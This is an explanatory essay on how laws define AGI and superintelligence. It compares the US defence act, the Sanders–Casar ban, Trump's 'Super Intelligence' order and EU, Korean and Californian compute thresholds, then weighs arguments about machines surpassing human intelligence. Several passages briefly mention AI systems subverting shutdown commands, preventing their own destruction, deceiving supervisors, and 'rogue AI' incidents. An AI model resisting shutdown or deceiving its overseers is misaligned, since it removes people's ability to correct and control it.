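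A **public notice** should tell people what might happen to them and what they can do. "Criminals can copy your daughter's voice, so ring her back before sending money" is more useful than a warning about AGI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They aim to mobilise people rather than inform them, but both require a message that people can relate to their own lives. A substitute such as "frontier AI" would mean little to most readers. The notice should use "AGI" when people are already asking about it, as many did in September 2026. It could then say, "Some company leaders say that AGI has arrived. Experts disagree about what the word means, and no law has changed because of the announcement."

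## Writing the concept into law

A legal definition determines who has to obey a law. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, the legal scholar Jonas Schuett sets out the requirements for such a definition. It should cover everything the legislature wants to regulate and as little else as possible. People should be able to understand it and tell in advance whether it applies to them. Officials should be able to apply it using evidence they can obtain, and it should still work as the technology changes. Schuett found that existing definitions of AI fail the most important of these requirements. He advised legislators to avoid the term and name the techniques, uses or capabilities that create the risk.

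It is hard to satisfy all these requirements at once. Road law sets speed limits, which any driver can check, but a driver can keep to the limit and still drive dangerously. The law therefore also makes dangerous driving an offence, which leaves some drivers unsure whether they have broken the law until a court decides. AI law contains both precise and vague rules, and vagueness does far less harm in an order to write a study than in a criminal statute.

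### The Pentagon's duty to plan for AGI

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual U.S. defence act, requires the Pentagon to prepare for AGI. The Secretary of Defense had to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. Its members include the deputy secretary and the second-ranking officers of the armed services. The committee must write a policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", study which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

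The section uses "artificial general intelligence" four times without defining it. It does define "artificial intelligence" by reference to an earlier defence act, and "innovation ecosystem" as a regional network of companies, universities and government bodies.

An earlier version, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems designed for specific tasks. Senator Mike Rounds introduced the bill that July. It would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" with almost the same members and deadlines. The enacted version has a different name and does not define AGI. Rounds wanted a strategy for adopting AGI, but the act requires one for the "risk-informed adoption" of "advanced or general purpose artificial intelligence", including ways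 for people to override it.

Rounds's definition does not specify which humans or which tasks count, and "potential" could mean what a system can do today or what it might do after another year of training. The committee could still have used it to determine that a superhuman missile tracker is not AGI, because a missile tracker does only one thing. Under the act as passed, the Navy and the Air Force could both comply while planning for quite different machines.

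The loose wording has already caused a mistake. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, summarises two of the committee's tasks as dealing with "advanced AI or AGI" and "advanced AI and AGI". The act's wording for those tasks is "advanced or general purpose" AI, which could include an ordinary chatbot. Busy officers will probably confuse the terms too, since even specialist lawyers did.

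The act also requires the committee's policy to cover systems "more advanced than any existing" advanced systems. Read literally, the phrase can never describe a real system, because any system becomes an existing one once it is built. This does little harm in a planning exercise, but a binding rule for companies with the same wording would never apply to any system.

The committee probably has bigger problems than the missing definition. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. By 30 June 2026 there was no public sign that the committee existed, although the Pentagon had no duty to announce it. The committee can supply the definition itself by stating at the start of its report what it took AGI to mean.

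### A superintelligence ban that would cover AGI

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law with far heavier consequences. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill came amid calls from industry and government for a pause in the most advanced AI development. The bill would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running, and have that regulator supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A person who tried to get around the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty".

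According to the sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system qualifies if it has, or could easily be modified to have, capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

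The first test is much easier to meet than the usual meaning of superintelligence. It is even easier to meet than Rounds's definition of AGI:

| Text | Term | How well the system must perform | How widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's usage | Superintelligence | Greatly exceeds the best humans | Virtually all cognitive fields |
| Rounds's bill | AGI | Matches or exceeds human intelligence | Most cognitive tasks |
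| Sanders–Casar bill | Artificial superintelligence | Matches or exceeds human performance | A broad range of domains or tasks |

Suppose a system equals people at 40% of cognitive tasks, spread over law, medicine, programming and translation. That is a broad range of tasks but not most of them, so the system would be a banned superintelligence under the Sanders–Casar bill but not AGI under Rounds's. Under the Sanders–Casar definition, the philosophers and scientists who argued in *Nature* that AGI already exists would have to conclude that companies are selling superintelligence to the public and that the new agency should supervise its destruction.

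Drawing the line this low is defensible because an agency that waits until a system greatly exceeds every human may find that the system can prevent its own destruction. Legislators who accept this argument could say openly that they want to ban AGI. Voters who support a ban on "superintelligence" may be thinking of a machine far beyond any that exists, and would be surprised to lose a product they use at work.

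Vagueness is a more serious problem when a law carries criminal penalties. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. A developer could reasonably ask whether "human" means an average adult or a specialist, and how much effort counts as an easy modification. The second question matters because connecting a model to better software can greatly improve its results, as it did with Astra's puzzle scores, and takes far less work than training a new model.

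The test about disempowering humanity is closer to what frightens people, but no laboratory can run it directly. An assessor would have to infer the answer from related abilities, such as evading shutdown. A better starting point is the provision in the same summary that directs the agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities "like subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorized cyberattacks", because evaluators can test for both. A bill that banned models with those capabilities would need no comparison with humans.

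### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

President Trump proposed the name "Super Intelligence" at the United Nations in September 2026, arguing that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, noted at the time that the name was already a technical term. Trump then asked his social media followers to choose between his name and "superior intelligence". His own proposal won with 65% of the vote, in a poll that drew over 50,000 responses. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the resulting order cites no other consultation.

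President Trump signed the White House order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September. It requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. The new name applies to everything that section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code already defines as artificial intelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes that definition, which covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Spam filters and programs that recommend films both meet this definition.

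The order did not change anyone's legal duties. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. The difficulty is with new documents. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, warns that organisations will have to manage two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems in some settings and not in others. If a new federal contract forbids a supplier to process records with "SI", the ban would cover the supplier's spam filter under the order's definition. But a supplier who knows the technical literature might ignore the clause, assuming that it refers to a machine that does not exist. The agency can prevent this misunderstanding by citing section 9401(3) in the contract.

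Agencies have not used the name consistently. Giella found that the State Department calls its Pax Silica supply-chain initiative a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" on a page that then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names.

The science adviser Michael Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of SI and any changes to the existing definition of AI. No proposal had appeared publicly by 6 December, though he may have submitted one privately. Any new statutory definition would need a vote in Congress. Representative Ted Lieu of California has promised that Congress will not use "SI" for ordinary AI, and he would reserve the term for a frontier language model at or near superintelligence.

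If Congress keeps the broad meaning of "SI", the law will contain two names for the same thing. If it adopts a narrow meaning like Lieu's, the statute will contradict how federal documents written since September use the term, and readers will have to check each document's date to know what it covers.

California refused the change within a day. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", whatever terminology the federal government adopts. The governor's announcement, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), describes this as "declaring the obvious". A company in San Francisco may now have to report on the same software as "AI" to the state and "SI" to a federal agency.

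The ambiguity is more serious in diplomacy. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Voice of America reported an agreement on human control of "military SI". According to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". No written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

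As Trump's order uses the term, "military SI" includes the targeting software and drones that armies use today. In the technical sense, it would cover only superintelligent weapons, so a government could keep its promise while deploying drones that choose their own targets. Chinese has separate terms for artificial intelligence (*rengong zhineng*) and superintelligence (*chaoji zhineng*), so a translator of an English text would have to choose one. The negotiators can avoid the problem by writing "artificial intelligence" in any binding text, or by listing the weapons and decisions they mean.

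### Laws that do not compare machines with people

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Among other duties, developers of such models must document them and give information to the businesses that build on them.

The Act imposes heavier duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models with high-impact capabilities. It defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The two American bills also use the verbs "match" and "exceed", but the Act compares a model with other machines, which evaluators can test. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission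 can designate a model below this threshold as having systemic risk.

Developers can estimate this number before they start training. For a standard language model, the total is roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). Two of the six go into the model's prediction and four into correcting the model afterwards. A small chatbot with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

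6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations,

which is about a fourteenth of the European threshold. A much larger model that uses 1 trillion parameters for each token and trains on 50 trillion tokens needs 3 × 10^26, or thirty times the threshold.

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including compute used in later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a university that trained such a model would avoid them. These duties concern "catastrophic risk", which is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer can check the compute and revenue figures from its own records. Only the assessment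 of catastrophic risk requires difficult judgement, and the developer must make it whether or not anyone calls its model AGI.

South Korea also uses a compute threshold. Its framework act leaves the number to a government decree, and the government's 2025 draft set it at 10^26. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) records that Korea, like the European Union, combines its threshold with a power to designate models, and that Korea also applies a test of how a system is used.

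These two are exceptions. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own but matter as markets or rule-makers, including Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the EU. They found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals that deal with general-purpose AI or its particular risks. Of these, 59 (58%) do not define general-purpose AI or any recognised part of it, such as generative AI. The other 42 contain 52 definitions in total.

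Seventeen of the 20 jurisdictions have at least one definition, and 15 of those use a description, a type of content, or both to decide what is covered. Just over two-thirds of the definitions do not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, which is what makes AI general-purpose. Many instead define generative AI by what it produces, such as text and images. Such a definition covers a toy that writes birthday poems but may miss an agent that mainly takes actions on a computer.

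Only five of the 20 binding instruments define the class of AI at issue, compared with nearly half of the guidelines, strategies and other non-binding texts. Schwab and colleagues regard this as a mismatch, and they are right about laws that impose duties on developers. A definition matters less in a law against a particular harm. For example, a law that forbids fake sexual images of real people can work without defining the models that make them, because the court only has to examine the image.

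The survey's limits affect how widely its figures apply. The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately, left out defence and national security, and stopped collecting on 30 July 2026. They also based their measure of a complete definition partly on the EU's Act, so it is unsurprising that only the EU satisfies every part of it. The count of instruments with no definition depends less on that measure and is more useful to anyone drafting a law.

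### Four systems under nine tests

The effect of these texts is easiest to see by applying them to the same systems. The four below are imaginary, but each resembles something that exists:

- **A chess engine** beats every human player and can do nothing else. Its training took 10^21 operations.
- **A small chatbot** answers questions, translates and drafts letters about as well as an ordinary adult, with frequent mistakes. It is the model in the calculation above, at 7.2 × 10^23 operations.
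- **A protein-design model** has learned from billions of protein sequences and proposes new ones. Its training took 10^24 operations.
- **A 2026 frontier model** completes programming jobs that take a skilled person a day, proves new theorems and works as an agent. Its training took 3 × 10^26 operations.

President Biden's 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, is the only text in the table that is no longer in force. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. "Court" means that the wording leaves a real dispute for a judge to settle, or for the committee in the case of the defence act.

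| Text and term | Chess engine | Small chatbot | Protein-design model | 2026 frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence act, section 1535: AGI | Not covered | Court | Not covered | Court |
| Rounds's bill: AGI | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Court |
| Sanders–Casar bill: superintelligence | Not covered | Court | Not covered | Covered |
| Trump's order: Super Intelligence | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
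| EU: general-purpose AI model | Not covered | Covered | Court | Covered |
| EU: systemic risk | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Korea: compute threshold (10^26) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| California SB 53: frontier model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Biden's order (revoked): reporting | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

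Some of these entries are judgement calls. The small chatbot is listed as "court" under the defence act because the act has no definition, and at least one senior researcher at Google holds that the first large language models were already AGI. Rounds's bill excludes the chatbot if "potential" refers to its present abilities, because the chatbot does not match people at most cognitive tasks. The chatbot is harder to exclude from the Sanders–Casar bill, because it matches an ordinary adult at translation, letter-writing and general knowledge, which might amount to the broad range the bill requires.

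That bill seems to cover the frontier model on any natural reading, though a defendant facing 20 years in prison would certainly contest this. The same model is a harder case under Rounds's bill because of the word "most". The answer would depend on which tasks the two sides listed and whether something like running a long project counted as one task or a hundred.

A general definition can be hard to apply to a specialised system such as the protein-design model. The model predicts the shapes of proteins, infers their functions and designs new ones. A lawyer could call these distinct tasks or three parts of one task. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which do not bind courts, suggest that the model is outside the Act because it does not generate language or turn text into images or video.

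The same model also matters most for biological safety, and only Biden's revoked order clearly placed a duty on its developer. Trump's order includes the model but places no duty on anyone outside the government. The laws in force in Europe, Korea and California rely mainly on a single compute threshold for all kinds of model, and a protein model can be state of the art at a hundredth of California's threshold. Biden's order covered the model by setting a separate threshold for one kind of training data. If a legislature is worried about engineered viruses, copying that separate threshold would do more than any definition of AGI.

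Every text excludes the chess engine except Trump's order, under which it counts as Super Intelligence. This is harmless as long as the label has no consequences. If Congress later required developers of Super Intelligence to get a licence and kept the order's definition, makers of chess programs would need one.

### How each trigger fails

A comparison with humans fails as a legal test because the prosecution and the defence in a Sanders–Casar trial could each call an honest expert who compares the system with different people. A legislature can write the comparison group, the tasks and the pass mark into the statute, but the statute will then resemble an examination syllabus and need constant revision.

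Compute thresholds are precise when they take effect but get worse with time. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the requirement halves every eight months, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 27 months and 10^24 in about 53. A model with that ability would then fall far below California's threshold while being just as dangerous. At the same time, cheaper hardware lets ordinary companies train models that cross the threshold but are no longer remarkable and may be harmless.

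Developers can also improve a finished system without much more training, by letting it reason for longer before it answers or connecting it to better software. A small model can learn from the answers of a large one, so legislators have to decide whether the large model's compute counts towards the small one's total.

In 2024 Newsom vetoed a California safety bill that used the 10^26 line together with a cost threshold, objecting that small, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the largest ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same line. This change is easier to defend because SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, so a slightly wrong threshold does little harm. SB 53 also requires a state department to review its definitions every year and recommend changes. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules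 for state agencies*, reports that by September 2026, after a series of incidents with rogue AI, Newsom had revived parts of the vetoed bill, including a "kill switch".

**Capability tests** come closer to measuring the danger, but the result depends on who runs them. In June 2026 the US government created a voluntary scheme for developers through the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Secrecy stops developers from training a model on the questions, but it also prevents them from checking for themselves whether their model qualifies. The scheme partly makes up for this by letting participants ask how the agency is likely to classify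 a model they are still building.

Even a public test's result can be disputed, because it can depend on the harness, as Astra's two scores showed. A safety statute should therefore require testers to use the best tools reasonably available and to publish their method, even if the questions stay secret.

A test may also come too late. A developer knows its compute budget before training begins but can't test a model until it exists. A law that requires a test only before release gives no protection against the model being stolen or misbehaving inside the company during the months when the developer is already using it.

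**Counting users** is simple but can give badly wrong results. Section 1533 of the same US defence act orders the Pentagon to assess its "major" AI systems, which it defines as those with at least 500 users a year in the department. It excludes systems still in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems may be available to only a few people. Under this definition, the Pentagon would have to assess a program that helps 600 clerks book travel but not one that helps 20 officers plan missile strikes.

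**Designation** by an official, which the EU and Korea use as a supplement, can cover a model that every formula misses. But it is slow and depends on the official's willingness to act against a powerful company. Developers need published criteria and a right of appeal, because otherwise they cannot tell whether they are complying until the official notifies them.

### Combining triggers

Because these triggers fail in different ways, a law can use one to make up for the weakness of another. The EU's Act does this with its general description, its compute presumption and its power to designate. A legislature that wanted to reduce the risk of AI-designed biological weapons could adapt the method as follows:

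1. A developer must notify the regulator before it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or a model that learns mainly from biological sequences with more than 10^23.
2. The regulator tests each of these models to see whether it gives people substantially more help in making a dangerous pathogen than they could get without it. It publishes the method and keeps the questions secret.
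3. If the model fails, the developer must protect it against theft and may give access only to approved users.
4. The regulator may designate a model below the compute lines if it publishes evidence of a similar danger. The developer may appeal to a court.
5. The compute lines expire after two years unless the regulator reviews and renews them.

The makers of the chess engine and the small chatbot would have no duties unless the regulator had evidence against them. The developers of the protein-design model and the frontier model would both have to notify the regulator, and the test results would determine whether they had further duties. The developer of a harmless protein model would have to file a form and spend some weeks on testing. That is a real burden on a university laboratory, so the legislature might reasonably pay for the tests.

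The scheme has weaknesses too. The word "substantially" leaves room for argument, and a developer could train a model just under the line in the hope of avoiding scrutiny. But the two sides would be arguing about how much the model helps with a pathogen, which an experiment can measure. The result would not depend on whether they agree that the frontier model is AGI.

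## Weighing whether machines will surpass human intelligence

Policymakers have to assume an answer to whether machines will surpass human intelligence when they ban superintelligence or plan the schools of 2050, but not when they write a rule about engineered viruses. People who argue about the question often mean different things by it. Some are asking whether machines will ever surpass us, even in a thousand years, and others whether machines will do so in every respect, from algebra to calming a frightened child. Anyone worried about loss of control needs to know whether machines will surpass people in the specific abilities that determine who can stop whom, such as breaking into computers, planning and deceiving supervisors.

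Searle uses the Chinese room to argue that machines don't understand, but he doesn't argue that their performance is limited, so the argument doesn't help with any of these questions. Most of the arguments below are about what machines can do, and a policymaker can examine their premises without being a mathematician.

### Turing's replies to the sceptics

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with his imitation game, then answered nine objections. His friend Robin Gandy considered the paper propaganda more than philosophy, meant to persuade people that computers could behave intelligently.

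Some critics said no machine would ever be kind, have a sense of humour, learn from experience or enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing suspected they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and each useful for only one narrow purpose. An official makes the same mistake if she infers what AI will never do from the assistant on her phone.

Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's proposed computer could not originate anything and would do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing answered that machines often surprised him. He also suggested writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it. Developers now do something similar when they train a model on examples, and they cannot predict everything it will learn.

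The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued that a machine would not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks. Jefferson's objection is about consciousness, so, like Searle's, it sets no limit on what a machine can do.

Turing also described people who hope that machines cannot think because the consequences would be too dreadful. He did not believe this argument was substantial enough to need refuting.

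His replies rebut several arguments that a thinking machine is impossible, but they don't show that anyone will build one or that it would surpass human intelligence.

### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good argued for that further step in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

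Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this into numbered premises:

1. There will be AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.
4. Therefore there will be AI++, or superintelligence.

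He allowed centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the next two. He also made an exception for "defeaters", such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. A successful international ban would be a defeater, so the argument does not imply that superintelligence is inevitable. The philosopher John Danaher's *The singularity overview and framework* (2012) similarly treats the explosion, the unfriendliness of the resulting machines and the inevitability of the process as three theses that need separate support.

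The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in an article published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's published paper does define them, but the complaint still has some merit. Nobody has a unit for measuring the difference in intelligence between a person and a mouse, and Chalmers admits that he is assuming a single scale of intelligence. Models that get full marks in mathematics and none for long-term memory are hard to place on such a scale.

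Chalmers supports his first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey physical laws, and that people will eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to approximate its behaviour. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which lets him set Searle's objection aside.

He also thinks it unlikely that the human brain is close to the limits of what physics allows. This is hard to dispute. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip goes through billions of cycles. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's skull, a constraint that doesn't apply to data centres. The brain is still far more energy-efficient, running on about 20 watts. But the argument from physics shows only that greater intelligence is physically possible. Someone still has to work out how to build it, and that could take a long time.

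### Whether improvement would feed on itself

Good's reasoning has a gap, because each improvement could take longer than the last. A machine might take a year to design a better one, which might then take ten years to design the next. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described the opposite case in 1985. If computer speed doubles after every two years of research, and computers take over the research, the first doubling takes two years. The next takes one year because the researchers now work twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The infinite series of doublings would finish in four years, though Chalmers accepts that physical limits would stop it before then.

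Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is willing to grant human-level AI but disputes the assumptions about how its intelligence would grow. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Growth of this kind usually flattens out, and Thorstad compares Bostrom's model with a well-known 1960 model in which the human population becomes infinite by 2026.

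His main evidence is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies put in enough extra labour and money to offset a roughly eighteen-fold fall in research productivity.

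In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treats the question as one about returns on investment, with thinking as the investment. Suppose each machine designs a successor that is twice as productive at research, and the first design takes 12 months. If each improvement is 1.5 times as hard as the last, the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months, the third takes 6.75, and the total approaches 48 months however many follow. If each is three times as hard as the last, the intervals are 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so Thorstad's evidence that they do doesn't by itself settle whether an explosion will happen. That depends on whether researchers improve faster than the problems get harder. Human researchers, who cannot double their own ability, have rarely managed this.

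Nobody knows these two numbers for AI research. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but a single acceleration is consistent with both cases. Bottlenecks also limit how much research can speed up. If a fifth of a research project consists of building chips and waiting for experiments, and more thinking can't shorten that part, the project can never go more than five times as fast.

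Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that intelligence will grow by several orders of magnitude in a short time, but many policies don't depend on such rapid growth. If progress became five times faster for two years, the change would be modest by Bostrom's standards but would still produce ten years of progress within one parliamentary term.

### Embodied skill and Gödel's theorem

Turing discussed an objection that others later made more famous, that no list of rules can tell a person what to do in every situation. A driver may know to stop at red and go at green, but not what to do if a fault makes both lights come on together. Turing replied that people can lack complete rules of conduct and still obey laws of nature, which a machine might reproduce.

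In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave the best version of the objection, arguing that experts mostly do not follow rules. A good driver sees what to do because she has a body and years of practice with it, and she could not write down everything she knows. At the time, AI researchers were trying to build intelligence out of explicit rules, and Dreyfus was largely right about that programme. But his argument was about what machines can do, and neural networks have since learned to recognise faces and write prose without anyone supplying the rules. Chalmers points out that Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system that works below the level of symbols, in which case engineers could build another. His point about bodies holds up best, because robots still lag well behind software.

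Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic contains a true statement it cannot prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can see that this statement is true, whereas a computer working within the system cannot prove it, so the mind must be more than a computer.

However, to see that a system's Gödel statement is true, a person must know that the system is consistent, and nobody could know this about a program complicated enough to match a human mind. Turing had already observed that nobody has proved that people are free of such limits. Chalmers adds that Penrose attributes human insight to physical processes in the brain that no algorithm can reproduce, and that engineers could in principle use the same processes in a machine. Even if the argument worked, it would deny computers only a peculiar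 kind of mathematical insight, and a program without that insight might still replace an accountant or shut down a power station.

### Complex systems

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) makes the most ambitious recent argument that machines will never surpass human intelligence. As materialists, Landgrebe and Smith accept that the mind is physical. They argue that human intelligence is the product of a complex system (the human body in its natural and social surroundings), that computers can only run mathematical models, and that nobody will ever have adequate models of complex systems.

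The formal part of the argument is about "ergodic" processes, in which following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. A borrowed example describes a gamble that is not ergodic. In each round, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average across many players grows by about 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she started with. If everyone starts with $100, the average over very many players after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while the typical player has 52 cents.

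Machine learning's guarantees depend on the assumption that the future will resemble the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that if human life is not ergodic, no sample of it is ever adequate, and good results on past data do not guarantee good results in the future.

That is a sound warning to anyone who buys a system based on last year's tests, but it has several flaws as a proof of impossibility. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet two lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith reply that real complex systems are not so simple, but then their argument must depend on complexity, because non-ergodicity alone is not enough. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean that a system will fail. People have no guarantee either when they start a new job or move to a new country.

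Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a review of their earlier book, finds that they sometimes use "cannot" to mean that we know of no mathematics that models complex systems, and sometimes to mean that no such mathematics could exist. They need the second claim but give evidence for the first, partly by citing the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. By contrast, Turing proved that no program can decide for every other program whether that program will eventually stop.

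Rapaport also doubts that a machine needs a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that self-driving cars require the kind of reliability that comes from mathematical proof. Rapaport would instead compare their number of serious accidents with that of human drivers. In November 2026, Fortune reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The same month, California barred those cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. Unusual situations do cause trouble, as Landgrebe and Smith would expect, but the cars can still be safer than human drivers.

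Landgrebe and Smith argue more convincingly against the possibility of copying a brain particle by particle. This would require knowing the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, which no one can measure. But Chalmers's argument requires only an approximate copy, and the developers of today's models did not copy a brain.

### A theorem about learning from people

Another argument for a limit has the form of a mathematical proof. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to produce human-like AI by machine learning. She has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. Her program only has to do slightly better than chance. For example, if two of ten possible responses to a situation are human-like, it has to choose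 one of those two slightly more than 20% of the time.

They then show that no feasible method exists, by the following steps:

1. Take a stream of data with a promise attached: either some small program predicts it perfectly, or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin.
2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that finding out which of these is true is intractable, which means that the work grows out of reach as the problem gets larger.
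3. Suppose that Ingenia had a feasible learning method. She could run it on the stream and check whether the resulting program beat a coin. That would answer the question.
4. Since no feasible method can answer it, she cannot have one.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that human-level AI is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades, and that existing systems are "decoys".

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the error in the third step. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to arbitrary data. A method that fails on arbitrary data could still work on human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure. A chess player's moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess. Guerzhoy notes that the same proof would show that computers cannot learn to tell bright pictures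 from dark ones, which they can easily do.

He does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues' weaker conclusion, which still stands, that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. Even a repaired proof would have limited consequences for policy, because it would be about imitating people. Machines can outperform people without imitating them well, as chess engines do when they win with moves no human would consider.

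### Human intelligence as a specialised kind

Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, objects to the word "general" because he regards human intelligence as highly specialised. He supports this with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns. A visual task amounts to sorting those patterns into "yes" and "no", so the number of possible tasks is 2^(2^1,000,000). A brain with 10^14 connections, each described by 32 binary digits, could perform at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) of them, a tiny fraction of the total.

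The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of those tasks consist of sorting noise in ways that nobody would want. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. LeCun's view also does not imply a limit on machine intelligence. If people are specialists, it should be easier to surpass them, and LeCun expects that machines eventually will, though he doubts that large language models can. Sublime (2025) similarly argues in *The AI Race* that present neural networks are a poor basis for AGI. Such arguments should matter to an investor in those networks, but they are not relevant to whether machines will ever surpass human intelligence.

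### What the results of 2026 refute

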